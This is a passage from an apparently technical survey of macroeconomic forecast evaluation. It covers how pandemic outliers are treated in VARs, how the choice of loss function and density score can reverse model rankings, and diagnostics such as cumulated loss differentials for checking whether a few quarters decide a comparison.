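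Schorfheide and Song found the opposite problem when they applied the scaling to their own model in 2021. The point forecasts were close to those from dropping the data, but the intervals were unreasonably wide because the estimated $\rho$ made the extra variance fade too slowly. Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Lenza and Primiceri's data ended in May 2020, so they had no evidence of how fast volatility would decline, and their value of $\rho$ came entirely from a prior centred near 0.8. At that rate, a scaling factor of 20 in May would still be about 5 in December. This allowance for uncertainty was sensible in June 2020 but proved too cautious for GDP in 2021.

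Whether a researcher drops the pandemic months or scales them hardly affects a comparison based on MSFEs. This decision can matter more than the choice of model when comparing density forecasts, which give a whole probability distribution.

### Letting the model find the outliers

Both of these treatments require the researcher to name the unusual months. An alternative is stochastic volatility, a method from before the pandemic that lets the variance of the shocks drift over time. The usual version makes every change in variance persistent, so after April 2020 it predicts years of turbulence. Carriero and colleagues added a second, temporary component. In their model, the VAR's errors are

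$$v_t = A^{-1}\Lambda_t^{1/2} O_t\, \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $A^{-1}$ captures how shocks to different variables move together, $\Lambda_t$ contains the slowly drifting variances, and $O_t$ contains one outlier factor per variable. Each factor is normally 1 but, with a small probability estimated separately for each variable, takes a value between 2 and 20 for a single month. Their preferred version adds another temporary factor for smaller, more frequent surprises.

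For US payroll growth, the estimated standard deviation of the errors was below 10 before the pandemic (in percentage points at an annual rate). With ordinary stochastic volatility, it rose to nearly 60 in April 2020 and was still around 20 in September. In the preferred version, it jumped to about 90 in April, but the persistent part never exceeded about 12, so later forecasts had much narrower ranges.

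To compare the models' fit, Carriero and colleagues added up the logarithm of the probability that each model had assigned to the next month's outcome. From 1975 to early 2021, the preferred version scored 244 log points higher than ordinary stochastic volatility, and 222 of those points came from forecasts made from March to June 2020. A VAR with constant variance scored 9,200 points lower, with about 7,550 of them from the same four months. The preferred version's gain is therefore mostly evidence about the pandemic and much weaker evidence about ordinary times. During the calm years from 1985 to 2007, ordinary stochastic volatility fitted better than the version with outliers.

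They also tested accuracy over 1975 to 2017, before the pandemic. The two versions gave nearly identical point forecasts. Density forecasts two years ahead improved for most variables, by as much as 15% for real income.

The same paper tests two simpler alternatives. One adds a separate dummy variable (equal to 1 in that month and 0 otherwise) for each month from March 2020. The other treats an observation as missing if it lies more than five times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the data) from the series median, and also replaces the extreme value at the start of the forecast. Both gave reasonable point forecasts, but their forecast densities were often much tighter because neither model allows for future outliers. The missing-data version scored 783 log points lower than ordinary stochastic volatility over the whole period.

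### Errors with fat tails

Bobeica and Hartwig replaced the normal distribution of the errors with Student's t distribution, in which large surprises are more common. The researcher names no dates and adds no volatility process. For a single equation with $\nu$ degrees of freedom (a low number means fat tails), estimation gives an observation with error $e_t$ and scale $\sigma$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\nu + 1}{\nu + e_t^2/\sigma^2}.$$

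With $\nu = 4$, an error of one $\sigma$ has a weight of 1 and an error of twenty $\sigma$ has a weight of about 0.012, so the extreme quarter stays in the residual and barely moves the coefficients.

This stabilised the parameters of their VAR for the euro area, and they found strong evidence of fat tails even in the data before 2020. It did not stabilise the Phillips curves, because inflation was fairly normal in 2020 while GDP, one of its predictors, took extreme values. The equation's errors were therefore small, so the weights stayed close to 1 and those values kept their influence. In a VAR, by contrast, the errors for GDP and inflation belong to the same distribution, so a huge GDP error reduces the weight of the entire quarter. Averaging the forecasts of many different Phillips curves gave some protection, because the changes in the individual curves largely offset each other.

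A researcher who compares a VAR with a single-equation model should therefore not assume that the same error distribution protects both. The gain from fat-tailed errors is also easy to overrate. In the published version of *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for inflation modelling*, Bobeica and Hartwig (2023) report that fat tails improved the VAR's forecasts, but that the sizeable gains during the pandemic came from adding information from outside the model.

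### Rescaling only on dates set in advance

If automatic detection works for 2020, it might seem wise to let it work on the whole sample. Álvarez and Odendahl (2022), in *Data Outliers and Bayesian VARs in the Euro Area*, tested this with ten quarterly series from 1985. They multiply the errors by outlier factors for individual variables and by a common one for all variables:

$$y_t = B_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{p} B_i y_{t-i} + o_t S_t e_t .$$

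In the first version, outliers can occur in any quarter. Álvarez and Odendahl found them in 2020, around the financial crisis and in the early 1990s. They then tested whether correcting for the earlier ones would have improved forecasts over 2002 to 2019. In a VAR with constant variance, the correction reduced the MSFE for GDP one quarter ahead by 11%. But it made density forecasts worse for most variables, with losses up to 42% higher for the exchange rate two years ahead. In a VAR with stochastic volatility, point forecasts were about the same and density forecasts were again worse.

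In the second version, the factors can differ from 1 only between 2020Q1 and 2021Q1. Álvarez and Odendahl recommend this version, which kept the parameters close to their pre-pandemic values without changing earlier data.

Álvarez and Odendahl's result conflicts with the US evidence. They ran a version of the outlier model of Carriero and colleagues and found density losses two years ahead 19% higher for the exchange rate and 16% higher for share prices than with ordinary stochastic volatility. Carriero and colleagues found losses 11% and 10% lower for similar variables at the same horizon. The exercises differ in region, period, data frequency and exact model version. They also differ in the form of the target, since Álvarez and Odendahl forecast the levels of these two series and Carriero and colleagues forecast their growth. It isn't possible to say which difference matters most. A researcher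 who wants outlier detection in every decade should first test it on her own pre-2020 data.

### Dummies and pandemic indicators as regressors

Adding a dummy variable for one quarter makes the regression fit that quarter perfectly, so the other coefficients are the same as if the quarter had been dropped. *Pandemic Priors* uses this equivalence to connect several of the treatments. It adds a dummy for each extreme month and sets in advance how much of that month's movement the dummy may absorb. If the dummies may absorb everything, the result is the same as dropping the months, as Schorfheide and Song do. In the paper's empirical exercise, the best setting discounted most of the information from the pandemic months but kept some.

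Statisticians distinguish two kinds of outlier here. An innovational outlier is an unusual shock that then spreads through the model's normal dynamics, and a dummy in the equation for $y_t$ describes this case. An additive outlier affects only the observed value in one period and leaves the underlying process alone:

$$\text{innovational: } y_t = \phi y_{t-1} + \omega D_t + e_t, \qquad \text{additive: } y_t = x_t + \omega D_t, \;\; x_t = \phi x_{t-1} + e_t .$$

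$D_t$ is the dummy and $\omega$ the size of the outlier. After a 10-point drop, the innovational version with $\phi = 0.4$ forecasts a further shortfall of 4 points, while the additive version forecasts as if the drop had not occurred. A 10% fall in GDP followed by an equal rebound is a single additive outlier in the level of GDP, though it appears as two outliers in growth.

The Statistics Norway researchers Boug, Hungnes and Kurita, whose work on household consumption appeared earlier, compared the two corrections. The additive correction gave better forecasts after the pandemic, as one would expect for a series that soon returned to its old path, but it would be the wrong choice for a series that never returned.

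Instead of dummies, a researcher can add data on the pandemic itself. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, argues that the economic data of 2020 contain a new kind of shock, a health shock, on top of the usual ones. Her VAR includes the monthly growth rate $v_t$ of a COVID indicator such as new cases, hospitalisations or deaths:

$$Y_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} A_i Y_{t-i} + \sum_{j=0}^{q} b_j v_{t-j} + g D_t + k P_t + u_t .$$

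Here $D_t$ is an optional dummy for March 2020, $P_t$ equals 1 from that month on and 0 before, and $u_t$ contains the errors. In a model with only unemployment and industrial production, adding the 2020 data drastically changed the estimated responses to an unemployment shock. Including $v_t$ restored the pre-pandemic pattern. It also reduced the estimated ordinary unemployment shock in April 2020 from 9.62 to 0.25.

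Davis and Ng (2021), in *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock*, point out that cleaning each series once and then running a VAR on the cleaned data is not the same as removing the pandemic's effect from every variable and every lag. Adding the indicator $v_t$ to the VAR as a regressor removes the effect from all of them in a single step.

Ng tests how variables respond to shocks, which doesn't show that the method forecasts better. To forecast with it, a researcher needs forecasts of the virus and an indicator that is still updated. Ng's source, the COVID Tracking Project, released its last data in March 2021. The New York Fed's rebuilt nowcast applies a similar idea through an extra factor that doesn't use health data.

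### What the treatment does to a ranking

Treatments with similar coefficients can still produce different forecasts because they differ in the forecast's starting point and projected uncertainty. The table compares them on each of these.

| Treatment | Who sets the dates | Start of a forecast made during the shock | Uncertainty about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping months | Researcher | Observed extreme data | About as before the pandemic |
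| Scaling with decay | Researcher | Observed extreme data | High at first, then fading |
| Stochastic volatility with outliers | Model | Observed extreme data | Somewhat raised, with new outliers possible |
| Extreme values as missing | Fixed rule | Estimated replacement values | Often narrow |
| Student's t errors | Model | Observed extreme data | Constant, with fat tails |
| One dummy per month | Researcher | Observed extreme data | Narrow |

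If the models in a comparison received different treatments, or some received none, a ranking may reflect the treatment more than the model. The risk is greatest for benchmarks, because researchers tend to take care over their own model and run the benchmark in its textbook form. Suppose a factor model competes with the autoregression from the invented example, and both forecast only ordinary quarters after the pandemic.

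| MSFE | Untreated | Extreme quarters down-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Factor model | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Factor model relative to autoregression | 0.79 | 1.14 |

Comparing the treated factor model with the untreated autoregression gives a relative MSFE of 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, an apparent improvement of more than a third. When both models are treated, the factor model's MSFE is 14% higher than the autoregression's. When neither is treated, it is 21% lower, because the factor model is more resistant to outliers, not because it forecasts ordinary quarters better.

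The fairest simple approach is to treat the pandemic data the same way in every model that has parameters to estimate. Dropping the same observations works for almost any model, including machine-learning methods, provided the researcher also drops later observations that have the extreme values as predictors. Scaling the error variance suits VARs and other regressions, and many other methods let the researcher weight observations. A no-change forecast has no parameters, so it needs no treatment and is a useful second benchmark.

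A single treatment may still suit one model better than another, so a grid of results with models in the rows and treatments in the columns is more informative. If a model leads in every column, the treatment is not driving its lead, but readers should know if it leads under only one treatment, and which one. Reporting only each model's best result will overstate accuracy, because with five models and four treatments, some of the twenty results will look good by chance.

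Lenza and Primiceri published their method in August 2020, so nobody could have used it for a forecast that April. Forecasts for the spring and summer of 2020 from models that treat the pandemic data are therefore reconstructions made with hindsight, like the rebuilt nowcasts. Forecasts from 2022 onwards largely avoid this problem. Treating the data in estimation does not settle whether to score the 2020 quarters at all.

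Few studies have compared treatments on data from after 2021, and the Norwegian result is among the most direct. *Inflation forecasting in turbulent times* applies VARs with Student's t errors or stochastic volatility to euro area countries that relied heavily on Russian energy, and treats the recent surge in inflation as a tail event. The surge creates a new problem for every automatic method, because the first months of a lasting change look exactly like outliers. A model that gives those months little weight will adjust slowly to the new level of inflation. A grid that covers 2022 and 2023 should therefore report inflation and GDP separately, because a treatment that protects GDP forecasts may make inflation forecasts adjust too slowly.

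## Choosing how errors are scored

A researcher has to choose a loss function to score the forecasts. Most comparisons use squared error, but Coroneo notes that absolute error has become more popular since the large misses of the pandemic and the inflation surge. Absolute error reduces the influence of extreme quarters, but it also changes which forecast counts as best, so a researcher who switches to it is judging the models by a different criterion.

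### Mean and median forecasts

Suppose a forecaster has a full probability distribution for next quarter's growth $Y$ in mind but may report only one number, $x$. The mean of the distribution minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error:

$$\arg\min_x E\left[(Y-x)^2\right] = \text{mean}(Y), \qquad \arg\min_x E\,|Y-x| = \text{median}(Y).$$

Expected squared error is smallest when the forecast $x$ equals the mean of the outcome $Y$, because that is where its derivative, $2(x - E[Y])$, is zero. Expected absolute error is smallest at the median. Raising $x$ slightly adds to the absolute error if the outcome is below $x$ and reduces it by the same amount if the outcome is above, so the two effects balance when each case has a probability of one half.

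The mean and median of a symmetric distribution are equal, so the choice between them rarely matters in calm years. It matters when a collapse is possible but unlikely. Suppose that in early March 2020 a forecaster saw an 80% chance of zero growth and a 20% chance of a 10% fall. Her mean is −2% and her median is zero. Forecasting −2% gives an expected squared error of 16, against 20 for forecasting zero. But the expected absolute error is 3.2 for forecasting −2% and 2.0 for forecasting zero, so she minimizes it by leaving the risk of a collapse out of her forecast.

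In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster always reported the true mean, and another reported 0.05 every time. The second had a lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, although its mean squared error was 50% higher. A third forecaster, who knew that absolute error would be the score and so reported the median, had a mean absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either announce the loss function or ask for a specific feature of the forecast distribution, such as the mean. Economic forecasters seldom receive such instructions, so a survey may mix means and medians.

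The same issue applies to models, because least squares estimates a mean and other methods estimate a median. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the median as its point forecast of unemployment and reports both absolute and squared errors. Forecasters who choose the mean must still choose a loss, since Gneiting shows that the mean minimises a whole family of them. *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts* (Bauer, 2025) cites work by Andrew Patton showing that losses with the same target can rank imperfect models differently.

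The change of loss reverses the ranking in the invented example with eighty quarters. The simple model's absolute error is 1 in each ordinary quarter and 12 in the shock quarter, and the complex model's is 1.22 and 8:

$$\text{MAE}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{79 \times 1 + 12}{80} = 1.14, \qquad \text{MAE}_{\text{complex}} = \frac{79 \times 1.22 + 8}{80} = 1.31.$$

The complex model is 18% better on squared error but 15% worse on absolute error. Under absolute error, it is the better choice only if shocks like the pandemic come more often than about once in 19 quarters, or roughly every five years, rather than once in forty years. The right measure depends on whether a 12-point miss does 12 times as much harm as a one-point miss (absolute error) or 144 times as much (squared error).

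### Limiting the influence of the largest errors

The Huber loss lies between the two. It is quadratic for errors up to a chosen size $a$ and linear beyond it:

$$h_a(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le a \\ a|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 & \text{if } |e| > a. \end{cases}$$

With $a = 3$, the simple model's loss in the shock quarter is 31.5 and the complex model's is 19.5. This gap of 12 is smaller than the complex model's extra losses in ordinary quarters, which total 19.75, so the simple model wins. With $a = 6$, the complex model wins. The ranking switches at about $a = 4.9$, so a researcher who picks $a$ after seeing the results is in effect choosing which model wins.

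Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, describes how a team at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology chose the Huber loss parameter $a$ for temperature forecasts. The team started by judging that the public would prefer five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, and would prefer a 9°C error with a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C. Absolute error contradicts the first judgement and squared error contradicts the second, but the Huber loss with $a = 3$ agrees with both.

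The second judgement rests on the view that a 9°C miss does little more damage to a forecaster's reputation than an 8°C miss. That view is hard to apply to GDP, because a government that misjudges a collapse by 12 points instead of 8 has to borrow a good deal more, and the Huber loss adds only a small penalty for the difference. The Huber loss does still penalise every extra point, and if the harm grows in proportion to the miss, squared error exaggerates it. This defence is reasonable for a budget but weak where a large miss could cause bank failures.

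The Huber loss has its own best forecast, which Taggart calls the Huber mean. In the March 2020 example, with $a = 3$, it is −0.75%. It would be the same if the possible fall were 20% instead of 10%, because it does not depend on how extreme the tail outcomes are.

Trimming goes further and drops the $k$ largest losses. If $e^2_{(1)} \le \dots \le e^2_{(T)}$ are a model's squared errors in order of size, then

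$$\text{trimmed MSFE} = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{t=1}^{T-k} e^2_{(t)}, \qquad \text{winsorised MSFE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\left(e_t^2,\, c\right).$$

Winsorising keeps every quarter but caps its loss at $c$, which many researchers set at a percentile of the losses. In the example, with a cap of 25, both models have a loss of 25 in the shock quarter, even though the complex model's forecast was four points closer. Dropping one quarter instead removes the shock altogether.

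The objection that a robust average hides the most damaging errors applies fully to a trimmed average. A trimmed average can still be useful for estimating how a model does in an ordinary quarter, provided the untrimmed average appears beside it. Trimming each model's own worst errors can remove different quarters for different models. Dropping the same quarters for all of them keeps the comparison fair.

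The median absolute error is the extreme case of trimming, and it can change which forecast ranks first. In Coroneo's figures for UK inflation forecasts three years ahead over 2019–2023, the Bank of England had a higher mean absolute error than a simple autoregression (3.06 percentage points against 2.93) but a lower median absolute error (1.63 against 1.76). The gaps are small, and there are only twenty quarters. But the large errors came from a lasting surge in inflation, so a measure that ignores them is a poor guide to how well either forecaster coped with it.

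Another approach divides each error by a measure of how volatile the economy was at the time:

$$\text{scaled MSFE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{e_t}{\sigma_t}\right)^2 .$$

If $\sigma_t$ is 1 in ordinary quarters and 10 in the shock quarter, dividing squared errors by $\sigma_t^2$ reduces the shock quarter's 144 and 64 to 1.44 and 0.64. Critics can fairly say that this excuses misses when the stakes are highest. The defence is that a miss in a chaotic quarter is weaker evidence about a model than the same miss in a calm one. Because this defence concerns the strength of evidence rather than the harm errors do, it suits significance tests better than rankings. *Forecasting Oil Volatility through Network Models with GARCH-Informed Correlation Weights* (2025) takes this approach, ranking models by ordinary squared and absolute errors and using volatility-scaled loss differentials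 for a test.

Scaling by $\sigma_t$ can also reduce the weight of the wrong quarters if $\sigma_t$ is estimated from past data. Suppose a researcher uses the standard deviation of growth over the previous 20 quarters, which is normally 0.5. It is still 0.5 when the shock arrives, so the shock quarter keeps its full weight. After a fall and a rebound of 10 points each, the standard deviation rises to about 3.2, and each of the next 18 quarters of the recovery gets about one-fortieth of its normal weight. An estimate centred on each quarter avoids this.

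Comparisons that cover several variables often scale each variable's errors by a fixed number. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates large language models' nowcasts of sixteen indicators. Five series measured in levels, such as payrolls, account for more than 99.99% of the summed squared error, so some scaling is necessary. But dividing by each indicator's average absolute value turns a small miss in real consumer spending into a large relative error, because its average is only 0.16.

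The table applies these losses to the two models of the invented example.

| Average loss over 80 quarters | Simple model | Complex model | Complex relative to simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.79 | 2.28 | 0.82 |
| Huber, $a = 6$ | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Huber, $a = 3$ | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Absolute error | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| Squared error capped at 25 | 1.30 | 1.79 | 1.38 |
| Squared error scaled by volatility | 1.01 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
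| Squared error, largest dropped | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Another drawback of squared error for extreme quarters is that squaring makes heavy tails heavier. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) estimates that even the loss differentials of some financial risk forecasts have infinite variance.

All the losses so far treat forecasts that are too high and too low alike. Coroneo also uses the linex loss, $\exp(\alpha e) - \alpha e - 1$, which penalizes one direction more than the other. With $\alpha = -0.5$, forecasting growth 12 points too high gives a loss of 396 and forecasting it 8 points too high gives a loss of 50, so the shock would dominate the comparison even more than under squared error. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the losses for the same errors are 5 and 3. In Coroneo's tests for 2019–2023, the results depended heavily on the loss, and the Bank's lead over simple benchmarks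 was significant most often under absolute error.

### Scoring density forecasts

A density forecast needs a score that takes account of the whole distribution. The two most common are the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), both written here as penalties:

$$\text{LogS}(F,y) = -\log f(y), \qquad \text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz .$$

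Here $y$ is the outcome, $f$ is the forecast density, $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than $z$, and $\mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}$ equals 1 if the outcome was no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise. The log score depends only on the forecast density at the outcome, while the CRPS depends on the whole distribution and equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single number.

Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by reporting the distribution she actually believes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, set out the theory. Switching from one to the other therefore leaves the ideal forecast unchanged, unlike switching from squared to absolute error. What changes is the price of a bad forecast. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, let $u = (y-\mu)/\sigma$. Then

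$$\text{LogS} = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 + \log\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi, \qquad \text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[u\left(2\Phi(u)-1\right) + 2\varphi(u) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The table compares a narrow forecast, with a standard deviation of 1, and a wide one, with a standard deviation of 5.

| Size of the miss | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide |
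|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.23 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 4.5 | 9.44 | 7.26 |

Suppose two normal forecasts, a narrow one with a standard deviation of 1 and a wide one with a standard deviation of 5, both miss by 1 in 78 quarters and by 10 in two. Lower scores are better. The wide forecast has the better average log score, 2.60 against 2.66, although it was far too wide in 78 of the 80 quarters. The narrow forecast has the better average CRPS, 0.82 against 1.40. The log score's penalty grows with the square of the miss, so missing by 10 adds about 50 points to the narrow forecast's score. Its CRPS for the same miss is about 9.4, slightly less than the absolute error. The log score's sensitivity to large misses helps to explain why four months of 2020 produced most of the log-score gains that Carriero and colleagues found for their outlier model.

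*Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) prefers the CRPS because it is less sensitive to outliers and rewards probability placed near the outcome. But the CRPS barely distinguishes a model that gave a collapse some probability from one that gave it almost none. In the table, the fall was a two-standard-deviation event under the wide forecast and a ten-standard-deviation event under the narrow one, yet their CRPS values are 7.3 and 9.4. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) gives hospital capacity as an example of when to use the log score, since planners may prefer too much caution to too much confidence. A bank regulator may have the same preference.

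The log score also has a computational problem. Many Bayesian models have no exact formula for the forecast density, so researchers average the density at the outcome over many simulated parameter values. When the outcome is far out in the tail, a handful of the simulated values dominate that average. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, show that the logarithm of such an estimate, $\hat{p}_t$, is on average too low, by approximately

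$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat{p}_t)}{2p_t^2},$$

where $p_t$ is the true density. In a simple normal model, this bias grows exponentially with the squared distance of the outcome from the forecast, and it tends to be worse in models with many variables. It can be large enough to change a ranking, so a large VAR might lose to a small one in 2020 partly through simulation error. Gustafsson and Villani recommend computing the total log score as the difference between two quantities, the log marginal likelihood (the log probability a model gives to a dataset as a whole) of the full sample and that of the training sample. Their tests found this far more accurate when the test data contained outliers.

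### Interval coverage and the G7 forecasts

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast interval. An 80% interval should contain about 80% of them. An extreme quarter counts as one miss however far outside it falls, so 2020 cannot dominate the result, but a forecaster can also reach the right coverage with uselessly wide intervals. The interval score corrects for this. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $\tau$, it is

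$$\text{IS}_\tau = (u-l) + \frac{2}{1-\tau}\,(l-y)\,\mathbb{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{1-\tau}\,(y-u)\,\mathbb{1}\{y>u\}.$$

The first term is the width, and the others charge for outcomes outside the interval. At 80% coverage, each point outside costs 10.

*Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (Becker, Krüger and Schienle, 2025) applies both measures to forecasts of annual GDP growth and inflation. It builds intervals around the point forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), using the IMF's past errors. The 80% interval is the point forecast plus or minus the ninth-smallest of the last eleven absolute errors. A huge error in 2020 ranks above the ninth, so it can widen the interval only as far as the next error in the ranking. An interval based on the standard deviation would widen much more. For example, if ten errors are 1 and one is 9, their root mean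 square is 2.9, while the ninth-smallest is still 1.

The coverage of these intervals was close to nominal over 2013–2023 but well below it over 2020–2023, when the 80% intervals for GDP growth contained only 36% to 56% of outcomes, depending on the horizon. The table shows forecasts made in the spring of the year before the target year, with an autoregression as the benchmark. The interval score combines 50% and 80% intervals, and lower scores are better.

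| Target years 2020–2023 | IMF-based | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, coverage of 80% intervals | 40% | 44% |
| GDP growth, interval score | 2.51 | 3.12 |
| Inflation, coverage of 80% intervals | 24% | 64% |
| Inflation, interval score | 2.24 | 1.37 |

For GDP growth, the IMF-based intervals scored better than every benchmark at three of the four horizons, despite their lower coverage. Becker and colleagues point out that the intervals' robust measure of uncertainty, which responded slowly to the shock, helped because moderate errors followed the 2020 outlier. The slow response hurt for inflation, where large errors continued after the first in what looked like a regime shift, and the benchmarks did better at every horizon but the shortest.

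The evidence is limited. Each coverage figure comes from 25 pairs of country and year, and the pandemic hit all seven countries at once, so there are far fewer than 25 independent observations. The study also doesn't separate the effect of slow updating from the quality of the IMF's point forecasts, and that quality probably explains part of the lead for GDP growth. Becker and colleagues call the results for these years illustrative.

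### Emphasising extremes without favouring alarmists

Some users care mainly about recessions and want a score that gives them more weight. Scoring only the quarters in which a collapse occurred would favour a forecaster who always predicts one. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this by weighting the possible values of growth instead of the quarters:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,B(z)\,dz .$$

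Here $B(z)$ is the squared difference inside the CRPS integral, and $w(z)$ is the weight on the growth rate $z$. To concentrate on falls of more than 2%, a researcher sets $w(z)$ to 1 below −2 and to 0 above. The score then measures the accuracy of the probabilities that the forecast gave to growth below −2%, −3% and so on. As *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) points out, the average score includes cases in which no extreme event occurs, so false alarms worsen it.

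The narrow and wide forecasts are again both centred on zero growth. If GDP falls by 10%, the narrow forecast scores 7.98 and the wide one 6.01, so the wide forecast does better by about 2 points. In each quarter when growth stays above −2%, the wide forecast is penalised 0.23 for the probability it gave to a collapse, while the narrow one is penalised almost nothing. The wide forecast therefore has the better average score only if such falls occur more often than about once in ten quarters.

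Lerch and colleagues tested the threshold-weighted score in a simulation with a forecaster who knew the true distribution in each period, one who knew only the long-run distribution, and one whose forecasts were always far too high. With all the weight on the highest 5% of outcomes, their scores were 0.018, 0.019 and 0.575, which ranked them correctly but barely distinguished the first two. The ordinary CRPS separated those two more clearly, at 0.46 and 0.57. In further simulations, tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at detecting the superior forecast than tests based on the ordinary log score.

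Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do the same for point forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) has since provided one. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) describes software for the density version and warns that a related score, which weights by the outcome, can be undefined when neither the outcome nor any simulated forecast value passes the threshold. For the threshold-weighted score, the researcher's main remaining decision is the threshold. Choosing a value because it isolates the second quarter of 2020 would bring back the hindsight that the method is meant to avoid.

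## Checking whether a few quarters decide the ranking

Whichever loss function is used, the losses are averaged over quarters, and the average does not show which quarters contributed most. A researcher can find out from the forecast errors alone by plotting the loss differentials, adding them up over time, sorting them by size, and recomputing the average without some quarters. The invented example illustrates these checks, with its shock placed in quarter 60 of 80.

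### Plotting and cumulating the loss differentials

The first step is to plot the loss differential for each quarter in a bar chart. Here the differential is the simple model's squared error minus the complex model's. In the example, it is −0.5 in 79 quarters and +80 in one. The influential quarter is easy to see, but bars of −0.5 are almost invisible on a scale that reaches 80, so a reader could miss that the complex model does slightly worse in every other quarter.

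Adding up the differentials over time makes the small ones visible. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, used this method to study whether variables such as dividend yields predict the equity premium, the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. The running total is the cumulated sum of squared forecast error differences, or CSSFED:

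$$\text{CSSFED}_\tau = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} d_t = \tau\left(\text{MSFE}^{\text{benchmark}}_{1..\tau} - \text{MSFE}^{\text{model}}_{1..\tau}\right).$$

The line rises in quarters when the model forecasts better than the benchmark and falls when it forecasts worse. A steady slope means one of them has a small, regular advantage, and a line that stays near one level means neither does. If a rise turns into a lasting fall, the model has lost its advantage. A jump comes from a single quarter with an unusually large differential.

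| Quarters of the example | Differential per quarter | CSSFED at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 59 | −0.5 | −29.5 |
| 60 (shock) | +80 | +50.5 |
| 61 to 80 | −0.5 | +40.5 |

The line slopes gently down, jumps, and slopes down again. A model whose squared error was 0.51 lower than its benchmark's in every quarter would have the same gap in MSFE and also finish at about +40.5, but its line would be straight.

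The plot also shows how the result would change with a different evaluation window. As Welch and Goyal point out, a reader can change the starting date by redrawing the zero line at the height the plotted line had reached by that date. If the example's window opened in quarter 61, the total would be 40.5 − 50.5 = −10, and the simple model would win. The complex model wins in every window that contains quarter 60 and loses in all others.

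Some authors, including Siliverstovs, subtract in the opposite order, so a falling line means the model is gaining. All cumulated figures below are converted so that a positive number favours the model.

The same plot works for other losses. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (2026) plots the cumulative CRPS for forecasts of growth in several countries. For forecasts one quarter ahead, a group of simple quantile models did better than a tree-based benchmark for most of the 2010s, but their relative performance worsened sharply after 2020.

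### Adding quarters in order of influence

A jump in the CSSFED is measured in squared percentage points, whereas published tables usually report ratios. Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, therefore introduced the R2MSFE(+R), short for recursive relative MSFE based on rearranged observations. The researcher sorts the quarters by the absolute size of their differentials, smallest first, and recomputes the relative MSFE as she adds each one:

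$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^2_{\text{model},(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^2_{\text{benchmark},(i)}}, \qquad |d_{(1)}| \le |d_{(2)}| \le \dots \le |d_{(T)}| .$$

The last value, $R_T$, is the ordinary relative MSFE. In the example, the ratio stays at 1.50 for 79 quarters and drops to 0.82 when the shock quarter is added.

The sorting matters because extreme quarters that come early dominate a running ratio calculated in date order. If the shock had come in the first quarter, that ratio would start at 0.44 and climb slowly to 0.82, and a reader could not tell from it that the complex model usually forecasts worse.

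For GDP, Siliverstovs sorts the quarters within each phase of the business cycle, adding all the expansion quarters first and then each recession in turn. The curve therefore reaches the relative MSFE for expansions before ending at the relative MSFE for the full sample.

A model's relative MSFE can rise even in a quarter when the model beats the benchmark, because each new quarter pulls the ratio towards that quarter's own ratio of squared errors. In the euro area in 2020Q1, the factor model's squared error was 14.7 and the historical mean's was 16.9, a ratio of 0.87. The CSSFED therefore moved in the factor model's favour. But the model's relative MSFE, which had been 0.39, rose to about 0.58, based on the totals implied by Siliverstovs's tables.

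When quarters are sorted by differential, a quarter in which both models miss badly can also distort the ratio. Suppose the example had an 81st quarter in which both models missed by 20 points. Its differential is zero, so it enters first and keeps the ratio close to 1. After the 79 ordinary quarters the ratio is only 1.08, and adding the shock quarter lowers it to 0.94. The extra quarter doesn't change the CSSFED.

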